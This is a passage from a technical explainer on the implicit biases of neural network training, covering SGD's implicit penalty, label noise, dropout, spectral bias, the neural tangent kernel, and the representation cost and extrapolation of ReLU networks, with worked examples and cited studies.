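They also tested the penalty on a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. Test accuracy was best at a step size of 1/64, 16 times the step size that gave the best training accuracy. They then trained with a much smaller step, 1/512, and added the penalty to the loss. The best penalty strength was again 1/64, and test accuracy was significantly higher than without the penalty. With the penalty, the same step size was best for both training and test accuracy.

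The theorem requires the step size times the number of batches per epoch to be small. These runs had about 1,560 batches per epoch, so at a step size of 1/64 the product was about 24. The experiments support the penalty as a useful description, but they are well outside the range the proof covers.

Another experiment tested whether noise alone explains SGD's advantage. Smith and colleagues replaced each step by $n$ smaller steps on the same batch. This leaves the noise unchanged to first order but shrinks the penalty $n$-fold. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% with $n = 1$ to 88.8% with $n = 16$, although every version trained for the same number of epochs.

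*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) later applied the same method to single steps instead of an average over an epoch, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applied it to Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp.

### Noisy labels move training along the curve

Suppose the label is $1 + \sigma$ or $1 - \sigma$ at random at every step. On the curve, the error that training sees is then never zero. Every step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, and on average $r^2$ is at least $\sigma^2$, so the difference between the weights decays towards zero. Training drifts along the curve to $(1, 1)$, where $a = b$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, $a^2 - b^2$ halves every six or seven thousand steps, while training from a nearby point reaches the curve within a few dozen. This drift is what gradient flow would produce if the loss contained the penalty

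$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}(a^2 + b^2).$$

Blanc and colleagues analysed this effect of label noise in 2020. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. Their experiments started from weights that fitted all the training data but did badly on test data. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at these points, because the gradient and the batch noise vanish there. They instead trained with labels flipped at random with probability 0.2. Test accuracy rose to that of ordinary SGD from a random start when the initial weights came from full-batch gradient descent, and to within 1% of it when they came from a deliberately bad fit.

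Whether a flat solution predicts better depends on the problem. In the two-weight model, flatness makes no difference to predictions because every point on the curve computes the same function, although the curvature at $(4, 0.25)$ is eight times that at $(1, 1)$. Flatness can affect predictions only if the functions that fit the data perfectly differ in the lowest curvature at which the model can compute them.

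The flattest perfect fit can differ from the one that gradient flow reaches from a very small start. The regression equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ is an example, if we write each weight as a product $w_i = a_i b_i$. The curvature at a perfect fit is then $(a_1^2 + b_1^2) + 4(a_2^2 + b_2^2)$, and its minimum for a given $w$ is $2|w_1| + 8|w_2|$. The flattest perfect fit is therefore $(5, 0)$, while gradient flow from a very small start leads to $(0, 2.5)$. Both solutions are sparse, but they use different inputs, so their predictions differ on nearly every new example.

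### Dropout and other added noise

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability $p$ during training and divides the output of the remaining units by $1 - p$, which keeps the average the same. In the two-weight model, with $a$ feeding a single hidden unit and $b$ reading it out, the output becomes $ab\,\xi$, where $\xi$ has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. Averaging the loss over $\xi$ gives

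$$\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2 + \frac{p}{2(1-p)}(ab)^2.$$

With $a$ fixed, the extra term is a ridge penalty on $b$ whose strength is proportional to $a^2$, the squared activation of the unit. Rudoler and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion for linear models in general. But the penalty depends only on $ab$, so it does not favour any point over the others on a curve where $ab$ is constant. It lowers the output to $ab = 1 - p$. With several units, the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squared contributions, so two units that each supply half of the output incur half the penalty of one unit that supplies all of it. Dropout therefore favours networks that spread the output over many units.

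The same averaging works for other kinds of noise, and the place where the noise enters determines what it penalizes.

| Noise of variance $s^2$ in | Term added to the average loss | Weights that minimize the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The input | $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2(ab)^2$ | $ab = 1/(1 + s^2)$, no preference between $a$ and $b$ |
| Both weights | $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2(a^2 + b^2)$, plus a constant | $a = b$ and $ab = 1 - s^2$, for $s < 1$ |
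| The label | A constant | $ab = 1$, no preference between $a$ and $b$ |

The last row shows that label noise has no effect on the average loss. It moves training towards $a = b$ only because the steps have finite size.

Data augmentation works like the first row because it changes the inputs but keeps the labels. For a linear model $w \cdot x$, random changes with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ add the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}w^\top \Sigma w$, which discourages reliance on whatever the augmentation varies. In the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, a little noise in the second input moves the solution close to $(5, 0)$. Engineers choose this bias by deciding which changes should not matter, such as flipping a photograph from left to right.

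### Normalization and the size of a step

A normalization layer, such as batch normalization, rescales its inputs, so multiplying the weights just before it by a constant doesn't change its output. We can imitate this in the two-weight model by dividing the output by $(a^2 + b^2)/2$, which gives $2ab/(a^2 + b^2)$.

The loss now depends only on the direction of the vector $(a, b)$, not its length. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the vector, and tripling both weights makes the gradient a third as large. A step then moves the vector a third as far, and since the vector is three times as long, its direction turns only about a ninth as much. The effective step size is thus $\eta/(a^2 + b^2)$.

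In a fully normalized layer, each gradient step is perpendicular to the weight vector and lengthens it, so the effective step size falls during training even when $\eta$ is fixed. Weight decay counteracts this by shortening the vector. Shrinking the weights can't simplify the function in such a layer, so weight decay acts through the step size instead. If $\lambda$ is the decay rate, the two effects balance when each step turns the weights through an angle of about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, that is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. Smith and colleagues left batch normalization out of their networks to keep them close to their theory.

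### Estimating the penalty from training

For most real networks, nobody can derive the penalty by hand. Rudoler and colleagues estimate it by gradient matching. They assume that the final weights minimize the training loss plus some unknown penalty, so the penalty's gradient at those weights must equal minus the gradient of the loss, which they can compute. They choose a family of penalties and fit its coefficients by least squares. A variant compares each update during training with the update that the loss alone would produce.

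In the two-weight model with dropout, the method can recover the true penalty if the chosen family contains it. With $p = 0.5$, training might end at $(1, 0.5)$, where minus the gradient of the loss is $(0.25, 0.5)$. The gradient of the candidate penalty $c(ab)^2$ matches this exactly when $c = 0.5$, which is the true coefficient. For a ridge penalty $c(a^2 + b^2)$, the best coefficient is 0.2, and it accounts for only 64% of the squared gradient. Such a poor fit suggests that the true penalty lies outside the chosen family.

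Rudoler and colleagues first tested their estimator on cases where the answer was known. It recovered L1 and L2 penalties of intermediate strength from ReLU networks trained with them. It also recovered the coefficient $\eta/4$ in Barrett and Dherin's modified loss. Rudoler and colleagues describe this result as a check on the estimator and do not claim it explains test accuracy.

The penalty equivalent to early stopping was harder to recover. In linear regression, this ridge-like penalty has a different strength in each direction, so with 10 weights it is a symmetric matrix with 55 unknown entries, and one training run supplies only 10 equations. Combining runs on 10 different datasets recovered the whole matrix. A single run was enough to fit only a diagonal matrix, which did not match the theoretical one. Adding this diagonal penalty to the loss and training without early stopping still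 gave exactly the same weights, so a penalty can reproduce a training result without being the true one.

For dropout they had no exact formula to check against. They trained 480 ReLU networks on MNIST and fitted a single ridge coefficient to each. In narrow networks the coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates, but the ridge penalty explained only a small part of the gradient. They then retrained ten networks that had been trained with a dropout rate of 0.3, starting each from its original starting weights and using the fitted ridge penalty in place of dropout.

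| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The ridge version, which used a single fitted coefficient, did worse than dropout in all ten cases. The coefficients were around $10^{-9}$, so the penalty hardly affected training. They were probably this small because the networks classified every training example correctly, which left very little gradient at the end of training from which to estimate them.

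### Does training need the noise?

If small batches help only by adding a penalty, it should be possible to get the same benefit without the randomness. Earlier attempts to do this mostly failed. For example, Geiping and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which full-batch gradient descent did not match SGD even after long training and careful tuning.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. With standard settings, the network fitted the training data poorly and generalized poorly. They then trained for more steps, limited the size of the gradients and added explicit regularization, including a penalty on gradient norms modelled on the one Smith and colleagues had derived. Test accuracy reached 95.68%, comparable to a strong SGD baseline with the same random data augmentation. Accuracy still exceeded 95% without random augmentation, when nothing in training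 was random after the start.

The result refutes the claim that networks need batch noise to generalize well, at least on CIFAR-10. It does not show that gradient descent has the same bias with and without noise, since Geiping and colleagues had to add a substitute for the noise. If anything, their success supports the view that the noise acts much like a penalty. They also argue that years of tuning for small batches have favoured SGD, so some of the gap in earlier comparisons may come from the settings rather than the algorithm. SGD still needs far less computation, because one full-batch step on CIFAR-10 takes as much computation as a whole epoch of small-batch training.

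## Fitting a sum of sine waves: low frequencies first

In linear regression, gradient descent fits some directions of the data long before others. Nonlinear networks also learn the parts of a target in a consistent order, which is easiest to see when the target is a sum of sine waves. The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes over a fixed interval. Almost any function can be written as a sum of sine waves, where the low frequencies give the broad shape and the high frequencies add fine detail.

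### Ten waves at once

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with 6 layers of 256 units on the function

$$g(z) = \sum_i A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z + \varphi_i),$$

with frequencies $k_i$ of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, and random phases $\varphi_i$. The data were 200 evenly spaced samples between 0 and 1. They ran 80,000 full-batch steps of Adam and tracked how much of each wave the network had reproduced, averaged over 10 runs. The network fitted the lower frequencies first. The order was the same when the amplitudes $A_i$ rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, although the fastest wave then contributed about 100 times as much to the initial loss as the slowest.

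Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency spectral bias. Xu, Zhang and Xiao found it independently in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) and named it the frequency principle. Xu, Zhang and colleagues then tested it on images in *Frequency Principle* (2019). Frequency here means how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change, not how fine the pattern in a picture is. A full Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, would take far too much computation for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. So they measured frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. In a second test, they averaged the outputs over similar images to get a low-frequency part and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. In both tests, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks fitted low frequencies first. The second test included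 VGG16, a standard deep image network.

High frequencies are also more fragile. Rahaman and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of a trained network, and the high-frequency parts of its output deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts. They concluded that the weights that can express high frequencies occupy a small volume of weight space.

### The neural tangent kernel

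The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, gives a precise account of this order. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ its error on example $i$, and $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ the loss. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rate $-\sum_i r_i \nabla f(x_i)$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output on example $j$ therefore changes at the rate

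$$\frac{df(x_j)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x_j, x_i)\, r_i, \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large for two inputs when the same weight changes move both outputs, so training to reduce an error on one input also changes the output on the other.

In general $K$ changes during training, but in the lazy regime it stays almost fixed. The vector of errors then obeys $dr/dt = -Kr$, with $K$ now a matrix that has one row and one column per example. Along an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error is

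$$p(t) = p(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is the formula behind early stopping in linear regression, with the kernel matrix in place of the input covariance. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ falls to 5% of its starting value after a time of about $3/\lambda$, so patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned first.

### Why fast waves take longer

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. Their network has one wide hidden layer of ReLU units with additive constants, and training changes only the hidden layer. A unit contributes to $K(x, x')$ only if it is active on both inputs. For two inputs separated by an angle $\phi$ between 0 and $\pi$, a random unit is active on both with probability $(\pi - \phi)/2\pi$, which gives

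$$K(\phi) = \frac{(1 + \cos\phi)(\pi - \phi)}{4\pi}.$$

The kernel is $\tfrac12$ for identical inputs, $\tfrac18$ for inputs a quarter-turn apart and zero for opposite inputs. Training therefore moves the output at each point according to a weighted average of the errors around it. Nearby errors add up when the error is a slow wave, because they have the same sign, but mostly cancel when it is a fast wave, because its peaks and troughs are close together.

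The kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so its eigenvectors on the circle are sine and cosine waves. Basri and colleagues found that the eigenvalue is $1/(\pi^2 k^2)$ for odd frequencies $k \geq 3$ and approaches the same value for even frequencies as $k$ grows. The table lists the eigenvalues their formulas give for a few frequencies.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to frequency 1 |
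|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 |
| 50 | 0.0000406 | 5,580 |

At high frequencies, learning time grows as the square of the frequency, so a sine wave of frequency 50 takes 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5. A wave of frequency 10 takes 217 times as long as one of frequency 1, rather than the 100 times the square rule would give, because the eigenvalue at frequency 1 is unusually large.

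To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves sampled at 1,001 points until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Training time grew with frequency $k$ as $k^{1.94}$ for networks with one and with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a ten-layer network with skip connections. On the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, it grew roughly as $k^3$, and they calculated that it would grow faster still in higher dimensions.

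These networks were small, and Basri and colleagues left open whether results about lazy training apply to large systems. Other arguments that networks fit low frequencies first do not rely on a fixed kernel. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a network needs large weights to produce steep changes in its output, and that gradient descent can only increase the weights gradually. In their experiment, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. Xu and colleagues proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, which are smooth and level off for large inputs. They showed that when the weights are small, a lower frequency contributes a larger gradient than a higher one for all but an exponentially small fraction of weight settings.

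### Eight samples of a wave

When many functions fit the data perfectly, the same eigenvalues also affect which one training reaches. Suppose the data are the values of $\cos\phi$ at eight evenly spaced angles. The higher-frequency waves $\cos 7\phi$ and $\cos 9\phi$, and infinitely many others, have the same values at those angles, so they also fit perfectly.

Lazy training favours the smallest change in the weights, so a network whose output starts at zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest total of $a_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $a_k$ is the amplitude at frequency $k$ and $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalue. High frequencies have small eigenvalues, so they add more to this total for the same amplitude. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) similarly compares the bias to an explicit penalty that favours smooth functions. In this example, the fit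 with the smallest total divides the amplitude among the matching waves in proportion to their eigenvalues. With Basri and colleagues' kernel, $\cos\phi$ gets 97.7% and $\cos 7\phi$ gets 0.9%.

If the true function were $\cos 7\phi$, the data would be identical, so the fit would be too, and it would be wrong almost everywhere between the samples. This effect is called aliasing. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of networks on the parity function, where flipping any single bit reverses the output, to aliasing.

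The starting weights matter here too. Suppose the network's initial output is $\cos 7\phi - \cos\phi$, which is zero at all eight samples. The training errors are the same as before, so lazy training makes the same change to the function, and the result is close to $\cos 7\phi$. Training does not remove high-frequency components that leave the training errors unchanged. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) therefore attributes the good generalization of ReLU networks to their mostly low-frequency outputs before training. The paper also found that networks with ReLU, Gaussian and sine units all learn low frequencies first, although at different speeds.

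### Noise, fine detail and physical equations

If the true pattern varies slowly and the noise varies quickly, a network learns the pattern first. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on two classes of MNIST digits by adding a wave of chosen frequency to the labels and measuring the error on clean held-out labels. Low-frequency noise raised this error substantially. With high-frequency noise, the error dropped early in training and then rose again as the network learned the noise, and making the noise stronger hardly changed the lowest error. This robustness depends on stopping early. Basri and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in test accuracy when they randomized half the labels of MNIST.

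Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, mention a recent hypothesis that spectral bias is the core principle behind the success of deep learning. Xu and colleagues found that low frequencies dominated the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 along the directions they examined, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But they examined only a few of hundreds or thousands of directions, and the bias helps only when low frequencies dominate the target.

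Learning low frequencies first is a drawback when the target contains fine detail. For example, a network can store an image by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, but with plain coordinates as input it produces blurry pictures. The same problem affects physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation by minimizing how much their output violates it.

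Xu and colleagues trained a network on Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, with a solution that combined slow and fast waves. The network learned the slow waves first. Xu and colleagues compared it with the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that repeatedly updates the value at each grid point from its neighbours. At each step, the Jacobi method multiplies the error in a wave with $k$ half-cycles by $\cos(k\pi/n)$, where $n$ is the number of grid intervals. For $n = 1{,}000$, reducing the error to 5% takes about 600,000 steps at $k = 1$ and only 60 at $k = 100$. Because the two methods complement each other, Xu and colleagues trained the network until it had learned the slow waves and then switched to the Jacobi method. This was faster than either method alone, provided they switched at the right time.

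The standard remedy is to give the network Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input at several frequencies. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reproduces a 2020 comparison by Tancik and colleagues in which a network produced blurry images without these features and detailed ones with them. In the circle example, replacing the input $(\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$ by $(\cos 10\phi, \sin 10\phi)$ makes frequency 10 as easy to learn as frequency 1 was before. Replacing the ReLU units with sine units is another remedy.

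Fourier features change which waves the network tends to fit, so the engineer has to choose frequencies that suit the target. With $(\cos 7\phi, \sin 7\phi)$ as input, the network would fit the eight samples of $\cos\phi$ with a function close to $\cos 7\phi$.

### When the order changes

Even on the circle, the order in which a network learns frequencies depends on its architecture. Basri and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and no additive constants cannot represent frequency 3 or any higher odd frequency, though it can learn frequency 4. This is because each hidden unit computes $\max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. On the circle, $z$ is a wave of frequency 1, and $|z|$ repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies.

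Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, argues that the frequency principle is a tendency that can fail for some starting points and distributions of error. Zhai studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer on the surface of a sphere, and counted the principle as violated when the error at a high frequency changes at least as fast as the error at a lower one. Part of the disagreement comes from this definition. Under the exponential law, an error $p$ shrinks at the rate $\lambda p$, so on the circle an error at frequency 10 shrinks faster than one at frequency 1 if it is more than 217 times as large. Rahaman and colleagues instead measured the fraction of each wave that the network had learned, and by that measure frequency 1 would still come first. But Zhai also reports that high frequencies can emerge faster when the hidden weights are trained, which a fixed kernel cannot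 explain.

Changing both the features and the loss reverses the order more clearly. In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) multiplied each ReLU feature by a window, so it affected only a small part of the input range. With the squared loss and only the output weights trained, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5 for models of the same size. She then used a loss suited to Poisson's equation that measures errors in the slope of the output. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so this loss weights the squared error at frequency $k$ by $k^2$, and the windowed network learned high frequencies first. Dolean corrected this imbalance by rescaling the optimizer's gradient steps.

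The arrangement of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the target by its frequency along the curve. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned high frequencies. A function that varies slowly across the plane can rise and fall many times along a curve that bends in and out, so a target with high frequency along the curve may have low frequency in the plane.

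The kernel's eigenvectors are sine waves only for special arrangements of the data, such as points spread evenly around a circle. In linear regression, the kernel is $x \cdot x'$, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues follow the directions in which the inputs vary most. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) proves a related result for networks with units such as tanh or sine, in the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth. If the variances of the starting weights and additive constants are at a critical point where the network neither loses nor scrambles the differences between inputs, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. Training then first fits the parts of the target that follow the main directions of variation in these responses, and those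 parts need not be slow waves in the inputs.

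## Joining points with a wide ReLU network: which curve, and what happens beyond the data

Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns the parts of a curve. The curve that a network ends with also depends on which curves it can compute with small weights. For one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, there is an exact formula for how large the weights have to be. Such a network computes

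$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i) + c.$$

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, defined the representation cost of a function $f$ as the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12\sum_i (a_i^2 + w_i^2)$ over all networks of this form, of any width, that compute $f$ or come arbitrarily close to it. The additive constants $b_i$ and $c$, called bias terms, are free. They proved that the cost is

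$$R(f) = \max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The integral is the total change in slope, and each sharp bend adds the size of its jump in slope. The second quantity is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right.

### Where the formula comes from

Multiplying $w_i$ and $b_i$ by a positive number and dividing $a_i$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Under this rescaling, a unit's penalty is smallest when $a_i$ and $w_i$ have equal size, and it is then $|a_i w_i|$. The unit is flat on one side of its bend at $x = -b_i/w_i$ and has slope $a_i w_i$ on the other, so $|a_i w_i|$ is also the size of the change in slope at the bend. Several units can bend at the same place and partly cancel, so the total penalty is at least the total absolute change in slope.

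Each unit is also active at exactly one end of the line, so the two end slopes of $f$ add up to $\sum_i a_i w_i$. The absolute value of this sum is at most $\sum_i |a_i w_i|$. The cost is therefore at least the larger of the two quantities in the formula.

A network can always reach the larger of these two lower bounds. The units $\max(0, x - b)$ and $\max(0, b - x)$ change slope by the same amount at $b$, but the first is active to the right of $b$ and the second to the left. Splitting a bend between them adjusts the end slopes without increasing the penalty on the weights, as long as the sum of the end slopes is no larger in absolute value than the total change of slope. Otherwise the end slopes determine the penalty. The straight line $f(x) = x$ has no bends, but its end slopes add up to 2. Its penalty is 2 because the network needs one unit for each half of the line.

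### Four points and many cheapest curves

Suppose the data are the points $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$. Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, ½ and 1, with bends at 1 and 3. The total change of slope and the sum of the end slopes are both 1, so the cost is 1. A single unit, $\max(0, x - 2)$, also fits all four points and costs 1. A curve that is flat up to 1, follows the parabola $(x-1)^2/4$ from 1 to 3 and then rises with slope 1 does too. The last column of the table covers a later case, in which the positions of the bends also matter.

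| Fit | Value at $x = 2$ | Cost, bias terms free | Cost, bias terms penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the dots | 0.5 | 1 | 2.288 |
| Parabola between 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.252 |
| One bend at 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.236 |
| Straight lines that also pass through $(2, 0.7)$ | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.098 |

Every fit has a norm of at least 1. The slope averages 0 between the first two points and 1 between the last two, so it must change by at least 1. If the norm is exactly 1, the slope rises from 0 to 1 without decreasing. All such fits are zero to the left of 1 and equal to $x - 2$ to the right of 3, so they all predict 8 at $x = 10$. They differ only between 1 and 3, and at $x = 2$ they can take any value from 0 to 0.5. Minimizing the norm therefore rules out needless wiggles, as in the last row, but leaves infinitely many curves.

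Savarese and colleagues proved that, for data with one input, joining neighboring points with straight lines and choosing suitable end slopes always gives a fit with the smallest cost, though generally not the only one. In one experiment, they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points, using a weight decay of $10^{-5}$. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers also learned functions that minimize this cost, although the formula covers only one hidden layer.

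### Penalizing the bias terms

Many practitioners leave the bias terms out of weight decay and expect it to make little difference. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved that it can make a large difference to which functions are cheapest. If $b_i^2$ counts towards the norm as well, a unit costs $|a_i|\sqrt{w_i^2 + b_i^2}$. Since the unit bends at $x = -b_i/w_i$, this equals its change of slope times $\sqrt{1 + x^2}$. Adding a straight line to the network at no cost, which removes the condition on the end slopes, gives

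$$R_1(f) = \int \sqrt{1 + x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx.$$

The penalty on a bend now grows with its distance from zero. In the four-point problem, the fits that used to have equal penalties must change slope by 1 in total, at positions that average 2. The function $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ curves upwards, so the fit with a single bend at 2 has a smaller penalty than any fit that spreads the change around 2.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that the smallest-norm fit is unique and has at most $n - 1$ bends for $n$ points. It also has the fewest bends of any perfect fit, unless the join-the-dots curve keeps turning the same way over six or more consecutive points. They found a counterexample with six such points, so minimizing the norm often minimizes the number of bends, but not always.

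The preference for few bends also depends on where the inputs lie. If every input in the four-point problem were 100 larger, the first and third fits would both have a penalty of about 102.005, differing by less than a millionth. A tiny error in training could then outweigh that difference.

In an experiment with 200 hidden units and a weight decay of $10^{-3}$, the network with penalized bias terms ended with two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. Without that penalty, the bends were scattered and the curve was almost smooth in places. But when the starting weights were small, both versions gave fits with few bends. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to gradient descent updating bias terms like any other weights, so the implicit bias applies to them even if weight decay does not. They consider it unclear whether fewer bends help on new data, since most guarantees depend on the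 norm and not on the number of units.

### Several inputs

With $d$ inputs, a ReLU unit bends along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the formula to this case, again with free bias terms and a free linear term. For odd $d$ and sufficiently smooth functions that are integrable, the cost is

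$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R} = \frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}} \int \left|\partial_b^{\,d+1}\, \mathcal{R}f(w, b)\right| dw\,db.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}f(w,b)$ is the Radon transform, the integral of $f$ over the hyperplane $w \cdot x = b$, where $w$ has length 1. The formula computes how strongly the network must bend along each hyperplane and sums the absolute values. With one input, the hyperplanes are points, and the formula reduces to the total change of slope.

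Shrinking a bump to a tenth of its width without changing its height multiplies the sum of squared weights needed to represent it by ten, so the fit that minimizes this sum does not put a spike at each data point. But the sum depends on derivatives whose order grows with the input dimension $d$, and it is infinite for some functions that look simple. For odd $d \geq 3$, the sum is finite for the bump $(1 - \|x\|^2)^k$, set to zero outside the unit ball, only if $k \geq (d+1)/2$. With two or more inputs, the sum is infinite for almost every piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region. Which functions count as simple also depends on depth. Ongie and colleagues constructed a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute with small weights, but that networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate arbitrarily well with bounded weights.

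*Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) proved that, among all functions with a finite cost, at least one lowest-cost fit to $N$ examples is a network with one hidden layer of at most $N$ units, plus a linear term. Reaching the lowest cost therefore doesn't require an infinitely wide network. Other lowest-cost fits may be much larger, as the parabola in the four-point problem shows.

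### When training finds the cheapest fit

Weight decay is the most direct way to favor functions with low representation cost. If a network has enough units, minimizing its loss plus a penalty on the squared weights is equivalent to finding the function that minimizes the loss plus the representation cost. This equivalence applies to the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

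For classification, small weights can emerge without weight decay. But in the earlier example with two ReLU units, training could miss the widest margin because neither unit started in a direction that led to it. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed how unlimited width can remove this obstacle. If the units start out pointing in every possible direction, those in the most useful directions outgrow the rest, because each unit grows at a rate proportional to its own size, as in the squared-weight model.

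Chizat and Bach proved that if training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin of any function with a variation norm of at most 1. Up to a constant factor, the variation norm is the representation cost with the bias terms included and no free linear term. If the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, adding irrelevant inputs does not shrink this margin. Training only the output layer instead maximizes the margin for a fixed kernel, and that margin has no such guarantee.

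Chizat and Bach assumed convergence rather than proving it. Their proof requires smooth units, so it covers squared ReLU units but not ordinary ones. The theorem also gives no estimate of the required width or training time. Their experiments suggest that ordinary ReLU networks behave similarly.

Without weight decay, the outcome of regression is harder to predict. Vardi and Shamir showed that even for a single ReLU unit, no function of the weights exactly describes which solution training reaches. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches the fit with the smallest norm when the inputs are perpendicular. In 2023, Chistikov and colleagues gave cases in which it instead finds the fit with the fewest units.

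Lai and colleagues showed that models with one or two units end close to the smallest-norm fit when the inputs have very many dimensions. Their proof allows arbitrary labels of comparable size and finite step sizes, but it requires the number of dimensions to exceed a large multiple of the square of the number of examples. For 100 examples with equal variance in every direction, that means well over 10,000 dimensions. Under these conditions, the set of examples on which each unit is active settles quickly. The four-point problem has more examples than input dimensions, so it is far outside this range, and the implicit bias alone does not guarantee the smallest-norm curve there.

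### Straight lines outside the data

In the four-point problem, every minimum-norm fit continues in a straight line beyond the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that named the frequency principle) found the same behaviour in trained networks with several inputs. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions along rays from the origin, outside the range of the training data. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variance in every case, across networks of different depths and widths.

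Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray because it has a finite number of pieces, but this doesn't determine how far away the last bend is. Xu and colleagues proved that for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in the lazy regime, the slope at distance $t$ differs from its limit by an amount of order $1/t$. Along a ray $x = tv$, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off at $t = -b/(w \cdot v)$, so only units whose weights are nearly perpendicular to the ray can switch far out, and their share shrinks like $1/t$. In experiments, the predictions often became linear close to the edge of the data.

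This means that ReLU networks cannot extrapolate most nonlinear patterns. If a network fits $x^2$ between −2 and 2 and then continues with the slope at the edge, it predicts 36 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 100. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The networks extrapolated linear targets well and, with suitable settings, also the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

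A ReLU network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear target correctly. Suppose every training input has a positive second coordinate $x_2$. Then $x_2$ and $\max(0, x_2)$ agree on all the data, and a ReLU network can represent either, whereas a linear model can represent only $x_2$. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network in the lazy regime learns the correct linear function everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when they restricted some coordinates to one sign or held one constant. They give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so that some combinations of features are missing. The next section covers a similar problem with missing combinations of bits.

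### Building in the right nonlinearity

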